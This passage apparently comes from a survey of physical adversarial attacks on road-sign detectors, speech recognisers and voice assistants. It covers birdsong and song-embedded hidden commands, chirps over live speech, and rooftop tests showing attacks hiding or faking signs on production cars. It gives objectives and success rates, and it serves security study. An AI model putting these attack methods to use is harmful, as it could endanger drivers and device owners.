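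Everyday obstructions can make sign classifiers unreliable, at least when they have the wrong training data. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) collected 5,746 photographs of signs, some partly hidden by branches, billboards and other objects. A detector trained only on fully visible signs was right on 95% of visible signs but only 64% of partly hidden ones, and did worst when more than about half the sign was covered. Other networks, trained on photographs that included partly hidden signs, reached 96% and 99%. Pasting squares and stripes onto clean training pictures helped much less, with accuracy on real partly hidden signs between 55% and 82%. Volunteers looked specifically for obstructed signs to photograph, so these figures do not measure how often a car would meet one.

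The position of the covered area matters in ordinary occlusion too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered parts of 30 UK signs and asked systems built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, what the signs meant. As the covered area grew to half the sign, answers got worse faster when the block could be anywhere than when it extended up from the bottom edge, which left the text and symbols near the top visible.

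Bad weather alone need not make signs harder to detect. On a driving dataset from more than 60 countries, the system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) had a miss ratio of 0.27% in heavy snow, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.52% in clear weather. But those categories describe the weather during the drive, so the results are weak evidence about how well the system detects signs with snow stuck to them.

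The shadow experiments provide the best evidence that a search finds failures beyond a classifier's ordinary unreliability. Zhong and colleagues retrained their classifiers with a random shadow on every training picture, as an engineer concerned only with everyday shadows might. Accuracy on clean signs barely changed. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on US signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, and the search needed several times as many queries. But an attacker free to choose the shadow's position still succeeded on most signs. Nobody has run the same test with leaves or snow.

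## Birdsong over a spoken command, and other disguised sounds

In the moth paper, Yakura and colleagues also attacked a speech classifier. They replaced the moth photographs with bird recordings, and the picture of a stop sign with a recording of a spoken word. In the resulting clips, a person says "yes" or "no" while birds chirp in the background, and the classifier labels the clip "stop".

### Chirps that change a word

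A digital recording is a list of numbers that represent the air pressure at a microphone, here 16,000 per second. Yakura's team generated the chirps with WaveGAN, which outputs such lists directly and builds on the GAN variant used to make the moths. They trained it with the same three-part objective as the moth attack, with "stop" as the target label.

The target model was a small classifier that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. It assigns a short clip to one of 12 labels, including "yes", "no" and "stop", but does not transcribe sentences.

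A moth patch replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas an adversarial sound is added to the recording. If *x* is the recording of the word and *G(z)* is the generated birdsong, the classifier receives *x* + *G(z)*, which still contains the whole word. This helps the disguise because people are used to following a voice over background noise, as long as the noise doesn't drown it out.

A sound's start time corresponds to a moth's position. The group did not search for the best start time and suggests doing so in future work.

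The group played two of the clips, one with "yes" and one with "no", to 25 crowd workers, who wrote down the words they heard and then anything abnormal they had noticed. All 25 wrote down the original words, and none identified "stop". Six mentioned birds in the background, and nobody found the clips suspicious.

This is better evidence of a working disguise than we have for the moths, which nobody showed to viewers. But the test was small. Even if 11% of all listeners would have found the clips suspicious, a group of 25 would include none of those listeners about one time in 20. The workers also heard the birds in a recording, where background noise is unremarkable, and people might react differently to birdsong in a bedroom at midnight.

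There is less evidence about the attack itself. The paper reports that the method produced working clips, but not how often it succeeded or how ordinary birdsong affects the classifier. The program mixed each chirp with the word digitally, so no loudspeaker, room or microphone could distort the sound. A classifier with 12 possible answers is also a much easier target than a voice assistant that transcribes whole sentences.

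### Hiding noise beneath louder sounds

The other way to avoid making listeners suspicious is to add noise they cannot hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this with a model of human hearing used in MP3 compression.

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. An MP3 encoder calculates which parts of a recording are masked and saves space by storing them less precisely. The attack puts its perturbation in those same parts. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) describes how to calculate the threshold below which an added sound should be inaudible. A program cuts the recording into frames of 10 to 20 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. It then finds the peaks, works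 out how far each peak masks nearby frequencies, and combines the results into the threshold.

Let *H(t, k)* be that threshold at time *t* and frequency *k*, and let *D(t, k)* be the size of the change made so far, both in decibels. Schönherr and colleagues calculate the remaining room for change as

$$\Phi(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

where λ is an allowance for exceeding the threshold. At each step, the program computes the gradient for every time and frequency and scales it according to the room left there. Suppose the threshold is 40 dB at one frequency and 10 dB at another, the changes so far measure 30 dB and 10 dB, and λ is zero. The first frequency has 10 dB of room and the second has none, so the next step changes only the first.

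The attack targeted Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that transcribes whole sentences. The group partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, and concluded that it also used Kaldi. The attack was white-box, and a program fed the audio files directly to Kaldi. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

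The attacker can also choose when each syllable of the hidden sentence occurs, since only the final text matters. A procedure called forced alignment finds the timing that best fits the existing sound, and using that timing made the attack stronger and quieter.

Speech researchers measure transcription errors by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Here the correct text is the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a strong attack. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. The table gives results for spoken recordings after 500 steps, with the group's own measure of audible noise.

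| Allowance λ | Word error rate | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing model | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from runs of up to 5,000 steps on spoken recordings with an allowance of 40 dB, which means the noise can have up to 100 times the amplitude of the loudest masked sound. Even in the least successful setting, which used music and no allowance, 91 of 100 attempts worked within 5,000 steps.

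Listeners could not make out the hidden sentences. In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and the altered ones with a rate of 12.61%. But another group that compared the two versions usually rated the originals higher, so the noise was often audible to people listening for it.

Some of the recordings in that comparison were of twittering birds, and for one of these, many listeners rated the altered versions about as highly as the original. Schönherr and colleagues recommend birdsong and music as starting material because they contain no speech that the attack has to overwrite. Their attack adds faint noise beneath a real recording of birdsong, whereas Yakura and colleagues use the birdsong itself as the perturbation.

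With sounds, as with images, a larger perturbation can be less noticeable. Szurley and Kolter made 100 recordings that DeepSpeech, another recogniser, transcribed as "open the door". Adding the hearing model to the objective made the perturbation larger, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but an automatic measure of perceived speech quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5.

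### What a room does to hidden noise

Echoes, background noise, the loudspeaker and the microphone all alter a perturbation that is played aloud. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested how well hidden noise withstands these changes. They made attacks with and without a hearing model, and with and without training on simulated room echoes, then asked 25 colleagues and friends whether single recordings sounded clean.

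| Recording | Judged clean |
|---|---|
| Original | 82% |
| Hearing model only | 36% |
| Neither | 14% |
| Hearing model and room echoes | 6% |
| Room echoes only | 2% |

The hearing model helped, but even its best result was far from the rate for untouched recordings. When the attack also had to work despite echoes, nearly every listener noticed something.

The extra noise helped little. In the main test, in a small office with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, none of the attacks produced the exact target phrase. When the researchers matched the simulated echoes more closely to the office, 8.4% of attempts succeeded for the phrase "please open the door".

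Other groups have done better. Szurley and Kolter report attacks that work through a loudspeaker and are "virtually imperceptible", although they judged this by the automatic quality score, not by testing listeners. Ettenhofer and colleagues also cite Metamorph, a 2020 attack that worked from up to six metres away. Its designers shaped the perturbations to resemble background noise such as bird chirps.

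Attackers who use sound face much the same problem as those who print attacks on road signs. If a sound has to be loud enough to still work after travelling across a room, the attacker has good reason to make it resemble something people expect to hear.

### Commands inside songs

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses music, which people play everywhere and radio and video sites can carry to many listeners at once. Voice assistants do respond to broadcasts; Schönherr and colleagues mention television commercials whose ordinary spoken words made Amazon's devices react to a purchase command.

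The attack works on the intermediate results of Kaldi, a speech recogniser. Kaldi converts each short frame of sound into probabilities for small units of speech, then looks for the most likely sequence of words. Yuan and colleagues fed Kaldi a clear recording of the command and noted the sequence of units that it decoded as the command. They then adjusted a song by gradient descent until it produced the same sequence. This took less than two hours for most songs.

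The song contributes to the command. When the group subtracted the original song and played only the perturbation, Kaldi no longer recognised the command. When they started from silence instead of a song, the attack worked, but the result sounded much like the spoken command. The program apparently uses fragments of the music as parts of the speech sounds, so it has less to add.

The group put 12 commands into 26 songs, making more than 200 altered versions. Several commands began with the words that wake an assistant, such as "Okay Google" or "Echo". Kaldi recognised every command when it received the files directly. To make songs that also worked when played aloud, the group added random noise during the search so that the commands would survive distortion by the loudspeaker and the room.

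In the over-the-air test, a loudspeaker in a meeting room played the songs from 1.5 metres away, an iPhone 6S recorded them, and Kaldi transcribed the recordings. The success rate is the share of the command's words that Kaldi transcribed correctly, which can give a higher figure than counting only complete commands.

| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
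| Laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

The perturbation had to be much stronger for the attack to work through a loudspeaker. In the files for direct input, the signal-to-noise ratio was 14 to 18.6 dB, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the song's power. In the songs for the loudspeaker test, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.7 dB, so the perturbation had 68% to 74% of the song's power. The paper understates this increase by calling it "slightly bigger".

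The group surveyed 204 crowd workers. Between 15% and 28% reported something abnormal in the direct-input songs, depending on the type of music, and soft music hid the command best. For the loudspeaker versions, the average was 65%, but 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% attributed it to the song itself. Nobody identified a word of the command.

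Yuan and colleagues set out to make the command hard to notice, but people heard the perturbation in the loudspeaker versions and took it for poor sound quality. Those versions therefore count as a disguised attack. The disguise would work less well on good equipment playing a song the listener knows.

The songs also fooled some software they were not designed for. iFLYTEK, a Chinese company whose recogniser many phone apps use, offers a transcription service and a voice-typing app. Both recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time. The transcription service scored 66% on "airplane mode on", and the typing app scored 0%. DeepSpeech decoded none of the songs correctly.

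In two further tests, the group uploaded a clip to YouTube and simulated a radio station with a small transmitter. The typing app recognised "open the door" in both tests, from up to half a metre away in the YouTube test. The app displayed the words on a phone's screen, so the tests show that a broadcast can deliver a hidden command, but not that a device would carry it out.

### A half-second chirp over live speech

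Yakura's birdsong was made for one particular recording, and an altered song is also prepared in advance. An attacker targeting live speech does not know beforehand what the person will say or when. In 2020, Li, Wu and colleagues designed a sound for this situation in *AdvPulse*. It lasts half a second, resembles a bird or a phone notification, and is meant to turn one command into another whenever it plays during the word.

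This is possible because the target models combine information from the whole clip before giving an answer, so a strong enough disturbance in one part can change the result. To make the timing unimportant, the group adapted the averaging method of Athalye and colleagues. Let δ be the chirp, *x* a recording of someone speaking, τ a random delay, *h* the echoes of a room and *w* background noise. Leaving out a filter that removes frequencies loudspeakers handle badly, the attack solves

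$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h,w}\big[L_f(x + h\otimes\delta_\tau + w,\;y^*)\big] + \alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + \gamma\lVert\delta-b\rVert_2$$

where δ with the subscript τ is the delayed chirp and ⊗ applies the echoes to it. The average covers many recordings of the word, so the chirp does not depend on one speaker's pronunciation. It also covers 218 echo patterns measured in real rooms and 92 samples of background noise.

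The last term provides the disguise by penalising any difference between the chirp and *b*, a real recording of a bird. This is simpler than training a generator, but it makes the chirp resemble one particular recording, much as the patch loss in PS-GAN makes a scrawl resemble one doodle, whereas Yakura's generator could use any sound that passed for birdsong.

Li and colleagues tested white-box attacks on the TensorFlow command classifier that Yakura's team had attacked, here with ten commands, and on a speaker recognition system, which identifies who is talking rather than what they say. In digital tests that varied the chirp's delay in one-millisecond steps, the attacks worked about 97% of the time on both systems. The range of delays was limited because the chirp always fell entirely within the clip. It covered half of each one-second command recording.

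The next table shows the results for attacks played through the air. In the rooms, the loudspeaker playing the attack was 2.6 to 2.7 metres from the microphone. A second loudspeaker played recorded speech in the victim's place.

| Place | Background noise | Command changed | Speaker misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 41.0 dB | 91.1% | 82.7% |
| Office, second layout | 41.0 dB | 92.0% | 92.4% |
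| Bedroom | 38.8 dB | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| Parked car, engine off | 35.9 dB | 100% | 96% |
| Parked car, engine idling | 42.8 dB | 98% | 96% |
| Car at 30 to 40 mph | 64.7 dB | 78% | 74% |

Four people also spoke commands live to a phone running the classifier while a laptop or loudspeaker nearby played the chirps. The attack failed in 3 of 240 attempts. In a separate test with one speaker, it worked every time at 1 and 1.5 metres, but only 68% of the time at 4.5 metres and 62% at 5 metres.

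The chirps worked even when they were well below the volume of the speaker's voice, which was 60 to 62 dB. They succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at 50 dB, and in 32 of 50 at 45 dB, which was close to the background noise of the quiet room.

These are the most thorough physical tests of a disguised sound described here, but they provide little evidence of how well the disguise works. The group measured how closely the chirps matched the bird recording but did not ask listeners about them. For the command attack, the match was 13.7 dB in the digital version and 6.0 dB in the version meant to be played through the air. At 6 dB, the part that differs from the real bird has a quarter of the bird's power. Someone might still mistake the sound for a phone notification.

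Longer sentences are harder to change. In a trial on DeepSpeech, one short sound over the word "kitchen" turned "kitchen lights off" into "unlock the door". The effect usually faded after two or three words, so changing "turn down the heat and start the music" required two sounds.

### Comparing carriers on commercial devices

Apart from the iFLYTEK tests, all of these attacks used models that the attacker could inspect. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) attacked speaker recognition in closed commercial products. They started from a few seconds of the target's voice and did not send the products any trial recordings to learn from.

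The method first uses voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. From the short sample and many public recordings, it produces a large amount of synthetic speech in the target's voice, which the group calls parrot speech. The group then trains a surrogate model on this speech and relies on attacks that fool the surrogate also fooling the real system.

Duan and colleagues compared three kinds of sound that could carry the attack, which they call carriers:

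- noise found by an ordinary search over the waveform, as in most imperceptible attacks
- changes to features of the speech itself, such as its pitch
- environmental sounds

Carriers that transfer well often sound bad, so success rate alone is a misleading measure. The group asked people to rate the speech quality of examples from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and built a statistical model to predict such ratings for new sounds. They then compared carriers by their transfer rate per point of quality lost. On this measure, a carrier that transfers 30% of the time and loses one point is better than one that transfers 40% of the time and loses two.

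The final attack selects the carriers that work well for the given voice, then adjusts their features to balance success against sound quality. It succeeded 47.9% to 58.3% of the time when played through the air to an Apple HomePod, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home. Its success rate was much higher than that of its predecessor, Smack, and its quality ratings were 10.7% higher.

A success rate of around one half is a serious threat when the attacker has only one sentence of someone's voice. But this attack changes the speaker the device identifies, while the birdsong and the songs change the words it recognizes. The final attack can also use several carriers, so its success rate does not show how well environmental sounds alone would work.

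The speech models in these tests are also old, so success against them is weak evidence about the assistants of 2026. The TensorFlow classifier follows a design from 2015, and DeepSpeech dates from 2014. The most recent audio attack in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, is from 2024 and works only on digital files. The survey is selective, so newer tests may well exist.

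### Voice commands in a car

A car is in some ways a good place for such an attack because it has loudspeakers, drivers often play music or the radio, and the people inside sit close to the microphones. Li and colleagues tested the attack in a 2013 Honda Civic, playing chirps through the car's own speakers at the volume of an ordinary car radio. At 30 to 40 mph, the chirps were quieter than the road noise but still changed the command in 39 of 50 attempts.

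In the Civic test, an iPhone at the front of the car recorded the sound for the group's own classifier, and the car's voice control was not involved. A loudspeaker played recorded words in place of a driver. Each row of the table for the car covers only five pairs of commands or speakers, with one recording for each pair and ten plays of the chirp.

The best disguise also depends on the setting. Birdsong would be out of place in a closed car at speed, but a notification sound or a noisy song on the radio would be easy to ignore. An altered song also contains a complete command, so it can work when nobody is speaking. That advantage disappears if the car's assistant listens only after the driver presses a button. A chirp that changes how the assistant hears the driver's words could still work, but it would have to coincide with them, and the driver might notice the wrong response.

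The effect of a successful attack depends on which functions the manufacturer connects to voice control. If a spoken command can change only the music or the temperature, the attack is a nuisance and perhaps a distraction. Access to navigation would let an attacker send the car to the wrong place, and access to messages or payments could cause harm unrelated to driving. A system that asks for confirmation before acting would give the driver a chance to stop the command.

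Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a voice-controlled vehicle do the opposite of what the driver says, and that it might steer in the wrong direction before anyone noticed. They mention the voice assistants of BMW and Tesla as examples of voice control in cars, but they tested neither and do not show that either one accepts steering commands. Their classifier recognises "left", "right", "stop" and "go", but only as labels for one-second recordings. In the experiments described here, no disguised sound operated a car's own voice control or affected its steering or brakes.

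## Laboratory sign attacks tried on four production cars

Researchers have tested attacks on road signs against the sign-reading software of cars on sale, a step they have not taken with attacks on speech. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues drove a new car past an altered "speed limit 40" sign, and the car's screen never showed the limit. But each of these early tests covered only one model of car, and Jia's group tried each attack on it only once, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang's group tried three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024,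 and most of the attacks failed.

### Three attacks, two signs and four cars

The group picked the three hiding attacks that had transferred to other detectors in physical tests.

One attack came from the group behind the original stop-sign stickers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted their method to the YOLOv2 detector. The program adjusted the stickers to lower the detector's highest probability of "stop sign", while moving and rotating the sign within the scene. Two rectangular stickers hid a real stop sign from YOLOv2 in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. They hid it from Faster R-CNN, a detector they were not designed for, in 18.9%.

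The second attack, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), interferes with the detector's hidden layers as well as its final output. The paper reports that it works from 1 to 25 metres away. The third is by Jia and colleagues, who added blur and low resolution to the simulated views. Their hiding attack worked in 71% to 98% of frames on four detectors it was not designed for.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to create each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. This produced 12 altered signs, which they tested alongside two unaltered ones for comparison. They set the signs up on the roof of a parking structure in bright sun, out of sight of public roads. Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

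The group told the manufacturers about its results but did not publish exactly which cars it had tested. It listed five models, one of them a decoy.

### Two successes in 30

Some of the cars could read only one of the two kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The attack succeeded all three times in two combinations, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car, and failed all three times in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

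Three runs are not many, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three one time in eight. But if many of the attacks had worked some of the time, some combinations would have had mixed results, and none did. The group could not easily have added more runs, because testing all 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed a lot over ten times as many runs.

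The small number of cars is a greater weakness. The group reports that the 6.67% is statistically significant, but the 30 results are not independent, because patches tested on the same car face the same software. The success rate would have been zero without the one vulnerable car and about twice as high with a second car like it. The study is good evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general, but it gives only a rough idea of how many models are vulnerable.

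The average understates the risk for owners of the vulnerable car. Two patches hid a stop sign from it every time, although they were made without access to its software. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems are much easier to fool than the detectors researchers use. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned this car's system to avoid false alarms or used an older design, but they could not check either explanation.

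### Why a high frame count can mean little

The two success rates, 6.67% and 51.6%, measure different things, since the original papers report the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the car tests measured success over whole drives. The same laboratory had already found a large gap between the two measures in a simulation.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed versions of the three attacks on a stop sign from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The most successful attack, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against YOLOv2, had a 71.2% success rate on single frames. But none of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

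Distance explains most of this. The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 did not detect even an unaltered sign, so the attack scored about 100% there without having any effect. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers hid the sign only within the last 10 metres, and by then a car travelling at 25 mph must already be braking hard.

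Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the stretch of road between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still stop. They also matched the sign sizes used in training to those a camera on a moving car records. These changes raised the share of drives in which the car ran the sign by about 70 percentage points on average. At 35 mph, the redesigned version of Jia's attack succeeded in all ten drives.

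An attack can therefore hide a sign from a whole driving system, at least in a simulation. But the simulated trackers kept a sign for only 5 to 40 frames without a detection, depending on the settings, which is at most two seconds at 20 frames a second.

### Spatial memorization

Three of the four production cars kept a sign in memory for far longer, at least 60 seconds. To test this, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it, waited 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. They also tried showing the sign for up to three seconds and waiting as little as 20.

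The group calls this spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it, which normally means driving past. This is sensible for ordinary driving, because a truck may block the camera's view of a sign, and a roadside sign leaves the frame before the car reaches the stop line.

In earlier work, Eykholt and colleagues had instead assumed that a real system would rely on "a majority of predictions, rather than a few frames", and noted that their attack fooled the detector in most frames. Suppose that a car checks for a sign at five independent moments, and that the attack has a 63.5% chance of working each time, which was their outdoor success rate. The attack would succeed 74% of the time under majority voting, but only 10% of the time if a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign.

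### Every moment or any moment

Spatial memorization has opposite effects on hiding and appearing attacks. To hide a sign, an attack must work at every moment when the car could store it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If there are *m* such moments and the attack's success rate at moment *i* is *f*ᵢ, then for independent moments

$$P(\text{hiding}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i)$$

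With a success rate of 0.5 at each moment, the results are:

| Moments | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

At five moments, the gap is 93.8 percentage points, the figure Wang, Xie and colleagues also give. To succeed in half of all drives, a hiding attack would need a success rate of 87% at each moment, while an appearing attack would need only 13%.

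The number of moments depends on the car's speed and on how long it must detect a sign before storing it. If that takes half a second, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time, so the last 30 metres before a sign contain four or five moments. At 5 mph, the same distance contains about 27. A hiding attack that works 95% of the time at each moment would succeed in 79% of drives at 30 mph but only 25% at 5 mph. The slow drives on the rooftop may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

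The moments in a real approach are not independent. A patch may work throughout the approach or never work, depending on whether it happens to suit the car's software. In the extreme case, where a patch either works at all five moments or fails at all five, hiding and appearing attacks would both have a success rate of 50%.

A success rate that varies with distance can widen the gap instead. In an example from Wang, Xie and colleagues, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but it fails in every drive as a hiding attack and succeeds in every drive as an appearing attack.

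### Earlier attacks rescored

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to rescore the published attacks. They printed the attacks on stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and measured the success rate at each distance. They then calculated the success rate for a whole drive, averaged over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The 1-second limit comes from the memory experiment, in which a sign was stored after one second in view.

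For the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, they rescored both a hiding and an appearing version:

| Version | Single frames | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Appearing, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The white-box hiding attack is three times as effective as the appearing attack when measured by single frames, but about half as effective over a whole drive. For six equal moments, the simple formulas give 43.7% for hiding and 87.3% for appearing, both close to the white-box results.

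The transfer results, which are averages over six detectors, change less. One likely reason is that the attack works almost everywhere on some detectors and almost nowhere on others, which brings the whole-drive rate closer to the single-frame rate.

The other two hiding attacks, from Eykholt's and Jia's groups, did worse, succeeding in at most 6.6% of drives even with white-box access. Across all three attacks, the transfer rate was about 40% when counted by frame but about 13% by drive, which was still twice the rate on the real cars.

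Rescoring also reverses Jia and colleagues' conclusion that appearing attacks are harder than hiding attacks. They reasoned that a hiding attack only has to remove a sign's features, while an appearing attack has to imitate them. Their results support this for a single frame. The next table applies the five-moment formulas to their transfer rates.

| Detector | Hiding, single frames | Hiding, all five moments | Appearing, single frames | Appearing, at least one of five |
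|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% | 77% | 54.7% | 98% |
| SSD | 95.4% | 79% | 28.2% | 81% |
| CenterNet | 97.6% | 89% | 19.7% | 67% |
| RetinaNet | 71.0% | 18% | 11.9% | 47% |

In single frames, the appearing attack does far worse than the hiding attack on all four detectors, but over five moments it does better on three of them. Its advantage would grow with more moments.

An appearing attack can therefore be crude. *Seeing isn't Believing* proposed nesting a pattern for short distances inside one for long distances. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added this to an appearing attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8% of frames. But the share of drives in which the attack worked at some point rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

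Because the car stores signs in memory, a defence against a hiding attack only has to reveal the sign long enough for the car to store it, but a defence against an appearing attack must reject the false sign every time the car could store it.

### What memory does not explain

Spatial memorization alone does not explain the results across the four cars. The car without it resisted every attack, even though it would not have stored an early detection of a sign that an attack later hid. The vulnerable car had spatial memorization, so the two successful patches must have hidden the stop sign throughout the approach.

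The simplest explanation for the first car is that the patches did not transfer to its detector. This may also explain many failures on the other cars, because a patch that has no effect on a detector will fail with or without memory. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed the detector's output for each frame, which the cars do not display. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore describe memory as one potential major factor.

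The researchers could rule out maps as the reason for the failures, since no map would include signs put up temporarily on a roof. They also found no evidence that traffic sign recognition uses anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer it, including the four they tested. If a car did use a map, hiding a permanent stop sign on a real street would be harder than hiding one on the roof.

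### The harder task for a moth

A moth or leaf meant to hide a stop sign from a car has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car is too close to react. Small disguises are badly suited to this. Liu and colleagues tested their scrawls within five metres of the sign, and a car with spatial memorization would probably have stored the sign well before then. The cardboard shadow used by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to working consistently enough, but it fooled only a classifier, so the attack did not require a detector to miss the sign.

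The moth, the scrawl and the shadow change a sign's label instead of hiding the sign. To turn "stop" into "speed limit 80" on a car with spatial memorization, the moth must both keep the car from ever storing "stop", which is hard, and get it to store "speed limit 80" at least once, which is easier.

Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test such attacks, but they discuss what would happen if a car's reading changed as it approached the sign. A small patch is strongest at close range, so it has less effect if the car keeps its first reading than if newer readings replace older ones, as they might for a speed limit sign. For a stop sign, they expect the driver to see the correct and incorrect signs together or alternately, so a moth that works only at close range might add a false speed limit without removing the stop sign.

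Making a car report a sign where there is none is easier than hiding a real one. The picture needs to work only once during the approach, and it can be much larger than a moth because it does not have to leave a real sign readable. In a UC Irvine (2025) press statement, Wang says that spatial memorization makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The 30 car tests covered only hiding attacks, so this conclusion rests on the rescored videos and the formulas. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a later test that supports it, in which disguised pictures made two production cars display false signs in 97% of runs.

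None of the patches on the rooftop imitated a natural object. Wang describes them in the statement as having "swirling, multicolored designs", so the study gives no direct evidence about moths, scrawls or leaves. Among patches that hide people from detectors, the disguised ones generally transferred less well, which suggests that disguised versions of the rooftop patches would also do worse. A leaf has no tuned texture, so the failure of tuned patches to transfer is weak evidence about leaves.

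## Roadside pictures that production cars read as signs

An appearing attack can use any surface that a car's camera passes, such as a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, so the attacker does not have to touch a road sign. Eykholt and colleagues introduced an early version in 2018, which they called a creation attack. Their stickers, which they expected people to ignore, made a detector report stop signs that were not there. They suggested that an attacker could use such stickers to disable a sign detector. More recent attacks use text-to-image diffusion models, which can make the false sign look like street art.

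### A stop sign without its usual features

The simplest of these attacks, which Sato, Yue and colleagues call the natural denoising diffusion attack, involves no search. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024), they asked image generators for stop signs that lacked a feature people use to recognise them, such as a blue or square stop sign. Detectors often reported a stop sign anyway.

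The requests changed up to four features: the octagonal shape, the red colour, the word "STOP" and the plain surface, which the group covered with a painted pattern. The resulting dataset has 45,820 pictures from seven generators and covers 15 kinds of object, including fire hydrants, horses and carrots. The table shows how often, on average, five detectors reported a stop sign in pictures from three of the generators.

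| Feature changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Surface pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Changing one feature usually left the detection rate above 50%. Changing all four reduced it to an average of 22% across the three generators, although the paper highlights the 32% for DeepFloyd IF. The detectors also differed widely. With all four features changed, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in 60% of DeepFloyd IF's pictures and YOLOv5 in none.

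All five detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs in which the stop sign is the only labelled type of road sign. A detector trained on it gets little training in distinguishing a stop sign from an odd sign that resembles one. Some of these errors may therefore be due more to COCO than to diffusion models.

### Hidden patterns or visible resemblance

Sato and colleagues have a different explanation based on non-robust features, which are patterns that image models learn to use in predicting a label but that mean nothing to people. A diffusion model trained on many images of stop signs may reproduce those patterns whenever a prompt mentions a stop sign, even if the sign it draws is blue and square.

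To test this, the group trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and a second on versions processed to remove such patterns. Each labelled 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs correctly. When all four features were changed, the first classifier still labelled 78% of the pictures "stop sign", and the second labelled 61%. The first classifier therefore seems to have used something that the processing removed.

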